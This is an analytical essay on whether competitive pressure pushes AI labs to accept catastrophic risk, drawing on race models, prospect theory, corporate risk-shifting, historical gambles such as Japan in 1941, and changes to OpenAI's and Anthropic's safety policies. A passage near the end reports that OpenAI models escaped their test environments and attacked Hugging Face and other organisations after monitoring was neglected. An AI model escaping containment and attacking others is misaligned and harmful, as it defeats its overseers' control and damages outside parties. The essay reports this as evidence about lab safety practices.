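The follower wins nothing but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so it can expect −40. Each player would rather lead than follow, even though leading is worse than if nobody had deployed. If the catastrophe costs 400 instead of 200, the leader can expect −50 and the follower −80. Leading is still better by 30 because both players bear the cost of catastrophe equally. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy despite an expected loss. This range widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

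The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous AI at the same moment, so waiting can't make anyone safer. In the other models, a lab that slows down removes at least some of the danger, and a big enough hazard does restrain it. Both assumptions can fit the same company at different times. Tan's fits a lab that believes its rival will launch next week whatever happens. It usually doesn't fit when a lab is deciding how quickly to develop its models over the next two years, because the rival's plans depend partly on the lab's own.

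How bad a catastrophe would be also affects the decision of a founder who thinks her own AI is safer than her rival's. In Tan's model, the worse the catastrophe, the more she wants to deploy first.

Tan's main remedy, besides making companies liable for unsafe AI, is to share the prize. If the follower in the example gets 30 percent of it, the leader's expected payoff is −22 and the follower's is −28, so leading is still slightly better. If the follower gets 40 percent, the leader's payoff is −26 and the follower's is −24, so neither player wants to go first. With an equal split, no prize is large enough to start a race, because only the leader pays the cost of deploying. Each player then deploys only if deploying is worthwhile in itself.

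Competing firms can also share the prize without a treaty. OpenAI, in second place, received about 36 percent of the business API spending that went to it and Anthropic in 2026, according to Menlo Ventures' figures. In Tan's formula, when the second player gets a share that large, the prize needed to trigger early deployment is 3.6 times as large as it would be if the winner took everything. Tan expects the first general AI to bring military and political dominance, so he assumes that the second player gets almost nothing.

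Tan suggests sharing the prize through a "windfall clause", a commitment to redistribute enormous profits from AI. Its effect on risk-taking depends on who gets the money. Suppose the winner of a contest with prizes of 100 and 0 must give half of its prize to the public. The prizes become 50 and 0, and by the acceptance formula a company with no other business will still take a risk of up to 16.7 percent. If the money goes to the loser instead, the prizes become 50 and 50, and the company has no reason to take any risk to win. A windfall clause that pays the public may be fair, but it does little to reassure a company that expects to be left with nothing if it loses.

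Companies can share prizes by owning parts of each other. If each of two rivals held a fifth of the other's shares, prizes of 100 and 0 would become 80 and 20, and the largest risk worth taking would fall from 16.7 to 10.7 percent. Google's stake in Anthropic already gives it a share of Anthropic's gains. But companies that profit from each other's success also have less reason to cut prices or improve their products, so competition authorities dislike such arrangements.

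*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that labs share computing power and data through an intermediary, which would charge a fee large enough to cover the extra risk from the faster progress that sharing allows. In the model, this eventually eliminates the suicide region. That result depends on direct deals between labs being expensive to negotiate and check, and on the intermediary starting before progress becomes too fast.

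Labs that publish their research share the means of winning rather than the prize. In Gan's model, if every lab published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real labs keep some findings private and publish others late, so some of the competition remains. Foreign rivals could also read whatever they published.

### Safety that customers will pay for

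Competition can also make companies safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency can pay for extra training that makes such accidents rarer.

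The competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. For three businesses selling moderately similar products, Tsoy's formulas imply that each gains about two-thirds more from reducing its accident costs alone than if all three made the same reduction. Part of that gain comes at its rivals' expense, as it does when a lab in Gan's model wins the prize, but here competition rewards safety instead of speed.

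The company that supplies the model may spend too little on safety, because it bears none of the accident costs and gets only part of the benefit of a safer model through the fees it negotiates. Stronger competition can also reduce total spending on safety, because businesses with thin profits gain less from each improvement.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the model, and this mechanism is weakest for those risks. Customers will pay to avoid harms that they suffer themselves and can trace to the product, such as wrong answers, leaked documents or an agent that deletes their files. They have little reason to pay to prevent harms that fall mainly on strangers.

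Suppose a carelessly built model adds a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, or $1.25 for each of eight billion people. A customer who cared only about herself would pay at most $1.25 to prevent that added risk, even if her purchase alone could prevent it. Since one purchase changes almost nothing, she would pay less. She might even prefer the carelessly built model if it was quicker or refused fewer requests. And if the danger comes from a model that a lab uses only for its own research, customers can't respond by refusing to buy it, because it isn't for sale.

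Some safety work helps with both kinds of harm. Training an agent to reliably follow instructions prevents it from deleting files it shouldn't, and might also make a more powerful model easier to control. Competition will probably lead companies to fund that kind of work. It is much less likely to lead them to accept a six-week delay, guard against spies, or test whether a model could help someone make a virus.

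### The prize and the number of rivals

In most of the models, a wider prize gap makes companies accept more danger when speed helps them win and others bear part of the harm. The results are less consistent on the effect of rivalry itself. With the prize and each lab's own business held fixed, Gan's model gives a 53 percent chance of catastrophe with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. But this result assumes that each lab accounts for a smaller part of the danger when there are more labs. If each lab's research is equally dangerous however many rivals it has, individual labs may slow down as others join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested.

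Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In their model, dividing the same resources among more firms also moves spending from safety to speed, which raises both the industry's total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. More rivals can therefore increase the danger even if the prize stays the same. A second competitor is much less of a problem when the runner-up does well and customers notice the harm, as with Tsoy's travel agencies.

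None of this work establishes that the AI industry has a wide prize gap. The prizes in each paper are assumptions, and the level of danger follows from them. The market's record so far suggests a moderate gap, and the lead changes hands within months, which suggests that arriving a little earlier brings little lasting advantage. But if managers expect a wider gap than the real one, the formulas should use the gap they expect.

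The models also assume that rushing adds danger and helps a company win. Nobody has measured how much market share a lab gains by cutting a month of testing, or how much risk the cut adds. If skipping tests led to failures that drove customers away, d could be negative, and companies would do better to be patient even if the winner took everything. If the tests rarely found anything, r would be tiny, and companies would skip them whether the prize was small or large.

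In these models, every company also compares average outcomes and stops when the risk outweighs the gain. Managers who fear losing what they have may not do this, and could take bets that fail the acceptance formula.

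## Do threatened companies gamble as threatened states do?

The race models assume that managers give gains and losses equal weight, but most people don't. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble's average loss was larger, at 3,200, but 92 percent chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80 percent took the certain 3,000, although the gamble was worth more on average.

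Kahneman and Tversky explain this with prospect theory, in which people compare each outcome with a reference point, usually what they have or expect to have. They avoid risks when above it and take risks to avoid falling below it. A founder who expects to win the AI race may therefore see second place as a loss and accept a bet to avoid it. If she had expected to come third, second place would be a gain, and she might refuse the same bet.

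### A race game with real money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and asked each to play a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half and earned more that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

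The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The loser kept only the earnings from the rounds, at most 2.4 points per round, so the contest was close to winner-take-all. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, if neither player ever changes course.

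| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

In the two riskier groups, a player does best by matching the rival's choice. Two safe players earn far more than two unsafe ones, but a player who stays safe while the other rushes gets almost nothing.

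Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but about 56 percent of choices were unsafe in both groups. They also expected a participant's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which 64 percent of choices were unsafe.

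They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants, and the clearest was that people responded to their rivals. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This may be because staying safe against an unsafe rival has such a poor payoff, as the table shows.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, players who were further behind chose unsafe development more often, but only if both players had been safe in the previous round. That result was barely statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). In the simple version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly less safe. Because there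 were several versions to choose from and no prediction made in advance, one borderline result could easily be due to chance.

Even if the effect is real, it may not come from fear. Only winners could suffer a setback, so players who were far behind risked nothing by playing unsafe unless they caught up, and even a calm player would gamble in that position. The experiment also offered every group the same prizes, so it didn't test whether a wider prize gap makes people less careful. In addition, no player's recklessness could hurt anyone else.

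Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 to 83 percent across models. The models also responded differently to being behind, and a smaller model that the researchers tested closely often failed to track the state of the race.

### Betting with the lenders' money

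A company can have a reason to take a bad bet even if its owners feel no fear. Suppose a firm owes 80. A safe plan will bring in 70, while a risky plan has a 40 percent chance of bringing in 100 and otherwise brings in 20.

| | Total | Lenders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Risky plan succeeds (40%) | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Risky plan fails (60%) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Risky plan on average | 52 | 44 | 8 |

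The risky plan is much worse overall, but the owners prefer it because they get nothing from the safe one. On average, the owners gain 8 and the lenders lose 26, for a combined loss of 18. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, because only a lucky result can save the firm.

Limited liability makes the gamble attractive. If the owners had to pay the firm's debts themselves, the safe plan would cost them 10 and the risky plan 28 on average, so they would choose the safe one.

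A firm's owners can also be tempted to gamble before it is insolvent. If the firm owed 60 instead of 80, the safe plan would leave the owners 10, but the risky plan would bring them 16 on average. With these two plans, the owners prefer the gamble whenever the debt is above 50. If the firm owed nothing, they would choose the safe plan, which would bring them 70 rather than an average of 52 from the risky plan.

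Winner-take-all expectations can therefore make a lab gamble by lowering what its managers think the safe plan is worth. If they believe second place earns too little to cover the lab's costs, careful work that will probably bring second place looks to them like the plan that yields 70.

### What distressed companies do

Economists call this behaviour risk-shifting and have looked for it in ordinary companies. In *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, Eisdorfer (2008) found it in forty years of data. Companies normally invest less when the future is more uncertain, but distressed companies invested more, and the investments they made at such times turned out to be worth less.

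Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found the opposite in 184 oil and gas companies. These companies must report how much they spend on exploration, where about 26 percent of wells fail, and on developing known fields, where about 4 percent fail. In the years when companies were most heavily in debt, the share of spending that went to exploration was about a fifth lower. That share also fell in the years before a bankruptcy. To check that debt was the cause, Gilje compared how companies reacted when commodity prices collapsed in 1998 and 2008, and got the same result.

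The companies that cut back most had borrowed from banks, had to repay soon, or had agreed to strict covenants, the financial conditions a borrower promises to meet. When a company breaks a covenant, its bank can demand changes, so managers had reason to avoid losses that could lead to a breach, even though the banks did not limit exploration directly.

*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) may explain why the evidence conflicts. It examines American industrial companies that hurricanes had pushed closer to failure. Moderately distressed companies moved into riskier lines of business with poor prospects, which made them more likely to fail over the next ten years. Highly distressed companies did not, because they had broken covenants and their creditors had gained control. A company may therefore be most tempted to gamble when it is in trouble but its owners are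 still in charge.

Managers may also gamble where lenders are less likely to look. Chen and Duchin found that distressed companies took more risk with financial assets that appeared in their accounts as cash reserves, so a company that drills fewer exploratory wells could still be taking more risk in other parts of its business.

None of these studies measures the kind of risk that matters most in AI, which is danger to other people. A bank wants its money back, but it may not care if a borrower saves money in a way that endangers strangers. In a 2016 study, Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that workplace injury rates rose when companies had more debt or less cash coming in. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, had more accidents. A distressed company can therefore become more dangerous even as it becomes more cautious financially, because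 maintenance and training cost money now, while accidents may never happen.

Safety testing at an AI lab resembles maintenance in this respect. A creditor who wanted the lab to conserve cash might welcome a cut in testing. The oil companies' caution is therefore poor evidence that a struggling lab would be careful about catastrophic risks.

### The savings and loan crisis

The best-known case of gambling for resurrection comes from American savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which used people's savings to make long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, S&Ls had to pay savers more than the old mortgages brought in. By the end of 1982, insolvent S&Ls numbered 415 and held $220 billion in assets, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, the government agency that insures bank deposits.

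Closing the insolvent S&Ls in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund that insured their deposits had only $6.3 billion. Many officials also thought the trouble would pass when interest rates fell. They let the S&Ls stay open, reduced the capital they had to hold, and allowed them to make new kinds of investment.

The S&L industry's assets grew by 56 percent in three years. Some of the new money went into casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC blames most of the later failures on risky property development. Savers had no reason to leave a reckless S&L because the government guaranteed their deposits. The cleanup eventually cost about $160 billion, more than six times the estimated cost of a cleanup in early 1983.

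Brewer and Mondschean (1992), in *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s*, tested whether shareholders gained from the extra risk. The share prices of S&Ls with little capital rose when they made riskier investments, as one would expect if someone else would pay for the losses. Depositors with balances above the insurance limit saw the danger at the time and demanded higher interest from S&Ls that held junk bonds or land development loans.

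Besides gambling, the losses came from a collapse in property prices in several regions and from theft by some owners. Macroresilience's *Negatively Skewed Bets and Fraud* (2009) reports that the economists George Akerlof and Paul Romer thought the evidence pointed more to looting than to risky bets. An owner who loots a company takes money out while he can and doesn't need its investments to succeed. But looters and gamblers both exploited a guarantee that had removed the lenders' reason to monitor the companies.

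An AI lab could get a similar guarantee if its lenders and suppliers believed the government would never let it fail. They would then have less reason to ask how the lab was spending their money. President Trump's AI adviser rejected the idea of a bailout in November 2025, but a lab whose collapse threatened several large suppliers might still expect one.

### Targets, survival and habit

What managers focus on can also affect how much risk they take. In a 1992 model, the organisation theorists James March and Zur Shapira gave a manager two reference points: a target for the company's performance and a survival point at which its resources run out. When she focuses on the target, she takes more risk the further the company falls below it, but when she focuses on survival, she takes less risk the closer the company gets to ruin.

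Two managers in the same position could therefore behave in opposite ways. The model also predicts that a company can be bold without being desperate. Google's managers could take large risks because their AI model was behind, even though Google was nowhere near bankruptcy. The moderately distressed companies behaved similarly after hurricanes, although Aretz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to creditors. OpenAI's managers would have both points to consider, and it is hard to say which would get more of their attention.

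Threats can also make organisations try fewer new things. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) reviewed earlier research and argued that people, groups and organisations under threat take in less information and concentrate control among fewer people, then fall back on what they already know how to do. This can be sensible if the threat is familiar, and Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that Staw and colleagues did not mean that rigidity is always harmful.

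Later studies offer some support. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov used a quasi-natural experiment and found that companies in danger of losing knowledge could become less flexible in their research. But in *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of work on the theory, concluded that researchers had often neglected its assumptions and done little to develop it, and called for clearer evidence of which threats make organisations rigid.

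Rigidity and risk-taking may be responses to different features of a threat. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* separates the features that matter in the rigidity theory from those that matter in prospect theory, and finds that threats had the effects earlier work predicted. A lab that loses many customers to a rival could be pushed toward both rigidity and risk-taking at once.

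A rigid company isn't necessarily a safe one. If a lab usually answers rivals by training a larger model and releasing it quickly, a rigid lab will do more of that. Rigidity might also preserve its usual safety tests, but those tests may not suit a model with new abilities. A lab can also become more dangerous without deciding to take any risk, if bad news stops reaching the people in charge.

Something like this happened at Nokia, once the largest maker of mobile phones. Vuori and Huy (2016) studied its decline between 2005 and 2010 in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*. Top managers feared competitors and pressed their staff for quick results. Middle managers feared their superiors and didn't tell them how badly software development was going, so the top managers thought Nokia was in a better position than it was. If the same thing happened at an AI lab,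 the withheld information might be that a model is dangerous.

### Leaders who gamble

Political scientists began applying prospect theory to governments in the late 1980s. Rose McDermott used it to explain why President Carter approved a risky attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980. Negotiations had failed for months and Carter was losing support at home, so he was well below any likely reference point. The mission failed and eight American servicemen died.

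Jack Levy, who reviewed this research in the 1990s, found the theory promising but hard to test on real decisions. Experimenters set the reference point and state the odds, but historians have to infer both from documents and may choose a reference point that makes the theory fit. Governments also decide in groups, and it isn't clear that a cabinet behaves like one person choosing between gambles.

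In 1994, George Downs and David Rocke offered an explanation that doesn't depend on psychology. Voters can't easily tell whether a war is going badly because of poor leadership or bad luck, so they may remove any leader who loses. This threat discourages leaders from starting foolish wars. But once a war is going badly, a leader who will lose office by making peace has a reason to keep fighting, even if victory is very unlikely. Soldiers suffer most of the harm, much as lenders bear most of the losses in the company example.

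On this account, the leader gambles even though the state might be better off accepting defeat. The leader's likely punishment also matters. Hein Goemans argued in 2000 that some partly repressive governments fight on because their leaders expect prison, exile or death even after a moderate defeat. A total defeat would hardly be worse for them, so they have little reason to settle. Germany's government in the First World War is one of his main examples.

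Managers usually lose less from failure than political leaders do. The heads of Inflection and Windsurf went to richer employers after their companies fell behind, and a founder who expects a similar job has less reason to take a long-shot risk to save the company. This is a reason to expect company leaders to gamble less than political leaders, unless they think that losing their company means losing everything they care about.

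### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States looks like a clear case of a threatened state making a desperate bet. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments stopped. Japan had been buying about 80 percent of its oil from the United States, and its navy had enough for at most two years. In return for restoring normal trade, the Americans wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where it had been fighting since 1937.

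Japan's leaders knew the American economy was many times larger than theirs. In September, the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without a dangerous operation that might save him. Hideki Tojo, then army minister, told the prime minister that a man must sometimes jump with his eyes closed from the veranda of the Kiyomizu temple, which stands high above a hillside in Kyoto.

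The historian of economics Kuniaki Makino has used prospect theory to explain Japan's decision to go to war. Economists working for the army had described Japan's weakness, which may have made war more attractive. The leaders believed that Japan was certain to decline without war. War would probably end in disaster, but it offered a small chance of keeping what they had, and people facing a certain loss often prefer such a gamble.

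But the leaders could also have been weighing bad options in the ordinary way. Suppose they valued accepting the American terms at 10, a successful war at 100 and a defeat at 0. Even if they saw only a 20 percent chance of success, war would be worth 20 on average, so a leader with no special taste for risk would have chosen it. Scott Sagan argued along these lines in 1988 that the decision was not irrational, because Japan's leaders thought every alternative to war was worse.

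Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify the Pacific, and hold out until the Americans agreed to negotiate, perhaps after Germany had won in Europe. They weren't planning to conquer the United States. They badly misjudged how the Americans would respond to an attack, so they may have made a terrible bet because they overestimated their chances, not because they wanted to take risks.

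Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) describes a less deliberate decision, in which many leaders doubted that Japan could win but none wanted to take responsibility for backing down. The navy's leaders were reluctant to admit that they couldn't win a long war against the country they had spent decades and large budgets preparing to fight. If Hotta is right, the government drifted into war because each leader was protecting his own position.

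It is also doubtful that Japan's survival was at stake. If it had accepted the American terms, it would have given up conquests in China but remained independent. Its leaders saw the empire as part of the nation, so a return to smaller borders felt to them like the nation's destruction. Executives could make the same mistake if they came to see leading the AI industry as their company's normal position. Second place would then feel like ruin even if the company could still cover its costs.

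### Threatened states that gave in

Japan is a famous case because it gambled and lost on an enormous scale. States that back down make less dramatic stories, so a list of well-known cases will make threatened states look more willing to gamble than they are.

Lenin's government accepted harsh German terms at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918 and gave up huge territories because it thought fighting on would destroy it. Czechoslovakia gave up its border regions without a fight in 1938 after its allies abandoned it. Denmark surrendered within hours of the German invasion in April 1940, and the three Baltic states accepted Soviet ultimatums that June. Finland, facing similar Soviet demands in 1939, fought and kept its independence, though it lost territory.

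These governments all faced a serious threat, and most chose the less risky course. Lenin's choice fits March and Shapira's idea that a leader thinking about survival becomes cautious. The Danish government could expect resistance to achieve almost nothing. Threatened states seem to gamble mainly when their leaders see some chance of success and think giving in would be nearly as bad for them as defeat. The owners in the company example similarly prefer the risky plan because the safe one leaves them nothing.

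### When could a company be bolder than a state?

A company will be bolder than a state if more of the possible harm falls on other people. Suppose a company is worth V to its owners and can gain 5 by skipping a safety test. The test would have prevented a catastrophe that destroys the company and does 1,000 of damage to everyone else. If r is the chance of this catastrophe, the owners gain on average if (1 − r) × 5 is greater than r × V, so the largest risk they will accept is

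5/(5 + V).

The owners will accept a risk of up to 4.8 percent if the company is worth 100, and up to 33 percent if it is close to failure and worth only 10. If they could pay for the damage and the law made them do so, the owners of the company worth 100 would accept only about 0.5 percent. A healthy company is therefore much more careful than a failing one, but limited liability still lets it accept far more risk than it would if it had to pay for the harm.

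A government bears more of the harm from an AI catastrophe than a lab does, at least if it cares about its citizens. About 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. If a catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage, spread evenly across the world's population, about $400 billion of it would fall on Americans. A US government that cared only about its own citizens would ignore about 96 percent of the damage, but a lab with a few thousand employees could ignore almost all of it.

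The difference shrinks if a government doesn't answer to the people it endangers. The war that Japan's leaders chose killed millions of people, many of them in countries that had no say in the decision, and most Japanese had little say either. Like a shareholder with limited liability, a dictator who can send others to die doesn't bear the full loss if his gamble fails, and he doesn't face a bankruptcy court that could take away his control of the army.

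Managers who fear that a catastrophe would kill them have as much reason to be careful as a head of state does. A company is therefore most likely to take more risk than a state when a catastrophe would do much more damage than the company could pay for but would leave its managers alive. A cyberattack on hospitals and power grids might be such a catastrophe.

### Who can stop the bet?

Lenders restrained the oil companies Gilje studied because they could step in when a company broke a loan covenant. The leading AI labs have fewer such lenders, and OpenAI had none in March 2026. OpenAI's shareholders have some reason for caution because they would lose their own money if a gamble failed, although its computing suppliers would share the losses.

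Some suppliers also set conditions, but these don't necessarily encourage caution. Google can hold back part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A lab about to miss such a target would have a reason to release a product sooner, whereas a bank's covenant might have led an oil company to put off a risky well. A lender who wanted safer AI would have to write safety into the contract, for instance by making further loans depend on an outside evaluator's report.

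A board can refuse a gamble but may not want to. Directors may favour bold bets if their shareholders have many other investments and can absorb the loss of one company. Managers often prefer safer bets because their jobs depend on the company. British law gives directors another reason for caution, since a court can make them pay personally if they keep trading after they should have seen that insolvency was unavoidable. American law is more lenient. At a lab whose founders control most of the votes, the board may also struggle to block a bet the founders propose.

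Regulators can restrain a company only if they act before its owners have nothing left to lose. Brewer and Mondschean argue that even with cheap deposit insurance, S&Ls might not have lent recklessly if regulators had stepped in early, made owners put in new capital, and closed insolvent S&Ls promptly. An AI regulator would have to watch a lab's finances as well as its models, because a lab that has always tested carefully might stop doing so when money runs low.

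No higher authority can stop a state from gambling. Allies can advise or threaten, and ministers can resign, but Japan's leaders didn't need permission from any creditor or court to go to war in 1941. More people can block a company's gamble than a government's. But those people are mostly protecting money, and a lab could satisfy all of them while taking a risk that would fall on everyone else.

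## Have AI companies taken more risk when rivals pulled ahead?

If fear of losing makes AI companies more reckless, a company's safety work should shrink when a rival overtakes it, and by more than it does at companies that kept their position. A hurried release doesn't show this effect, because companies in every industry hurry.

Suppose two labs each test a new model for 30 days. A rival then overtakes the first lab, which cuts its testing to 20 days, while the second lab keeps its position and cuts to 25. Haste across the industry could explain five of the first lab's ten lost days. Falling behind might explain the other five, unless the first lab found a faster way to run the same tests.

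AI labs don't regularly publish figures on how much risk they take, so the evidence is mostly changes to written policies, leaks from employees, and decisions to release or withhold particular models.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several reasons companies may neglect safety regardless of their rank. An AI company may not have enough money to pay for the harm it does, its founders may be overconfident, and its safety research may help rivals who paid nothing for it. Leading and trailing companies both face these problems, so the problems can't easily explain a drop in safety work just after a rival moves ahead. Financial distress, also on Trout's list, is harder to separate from the effect of a rival's lead, since a company that falls behind may also run short of money.

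### OpenAI's right to lower its safeguards

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy on what protections a dangerous model needs. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes a new clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a system. It may then lower its own safeguards only if it judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, by which it means a disaster that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or one that costs hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence that they are stronger.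 An internal safety group advises on these decisions, but the chief executive or a deputy makes them, and the board can reverse them.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. But OpenAI could have wanted the clause without fearing that it would lose to rivals. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, refusing the same help in ChatGPT prevents few attacks and still inconveniences honest users.

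The least careful developer could end up setting the safety standard for other labs. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 on some scale and a rival releases a model whose safeguards rate 20. OpenAI could lower its own to 21 if it judged the added risk to be small, and any other lab with the same rule could follow.

Still, the clause depends on a rival's carelessness, so a careful competitor could move far ahead of OpenAI without triggering it. OpenAI also wrote the clause when most observers saw it as the leader, so the clause is poor evidence of what companies do after they fall behind.

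### Less time for tests

The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times wrote that month that testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a later model.

OpenAI's framework gives a partial explanation. New methods let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it was building automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional, slower expert reviews. Automated tests can do some of the old work much faster, but they are less likely to find dangers that nobody thought to test for, which months of expert probing might reveal.

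Anthropic also relaxed its testing schedule. In October 2024 it began allowing six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Neither company had just lost a lead when it made these changes, so ordinary haste or better methods could explain both.

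In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, after Google released a model that alarmed OpenAI's managers. OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the memo. The model must have been nearly finished when Altman wrote the memo, so the short interval is weak evidence of whether OpenAI cut any tests.

### Warnings before a break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned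 it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response, according to the extract in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

OpenAI's case most closely matches the predicted pattern. The company was losing ground to Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and its executives put a release date ahead of better monitoring. In 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security said that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab that had grown extremely fast for four years and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its own systems.

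But OpenAI's security problems began much earlier. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some staff were raising concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when the company had no commercial lead to lose. The executives may have been following an old habit, or they may have thought an escape unlikely. An email citing Anthropic's next launch would be much better evidence that they feared a rival than one citing OpenAI's own deadline.

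OpenAI's spokesman told the Times that the company takes every safety report seriously. He added that it had slowed some AI development and was changing its safeguards for research and testing, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptably low, and to pause if it couldn't prepare those measures in time. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this promise. The new version recommends strict protections for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

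Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change by telling Time magazine that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (both quoted in Futurism). The policy likewise says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

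Anthropic was therefore openly worried about falling behind, but it hadn't fallen behind. The policy states that the situation it describes had "not yet arisen". Anthropic was gaining on its rivals that winter, and the research firm Counterpoint put its share of worldwide language model revenue at 31.4 percent in the first quarter, slightly more than OpenAI's, according to Memorandum's *Anthropic's Billion-Dollar Contradiction* (2026). Anthropic weakened its promise because it expected that keeping the promise would put it at a disadvantage.

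*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, shows that the old promise had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version, in 2024, extended this to any case in which another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also point out that it kept all its existing protections in 2026. For future protections, Anthropic now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead, instead of strict ones that it could lower if rivals were careless.

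An appendix to version 3.0 spells out how Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
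| A rival has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

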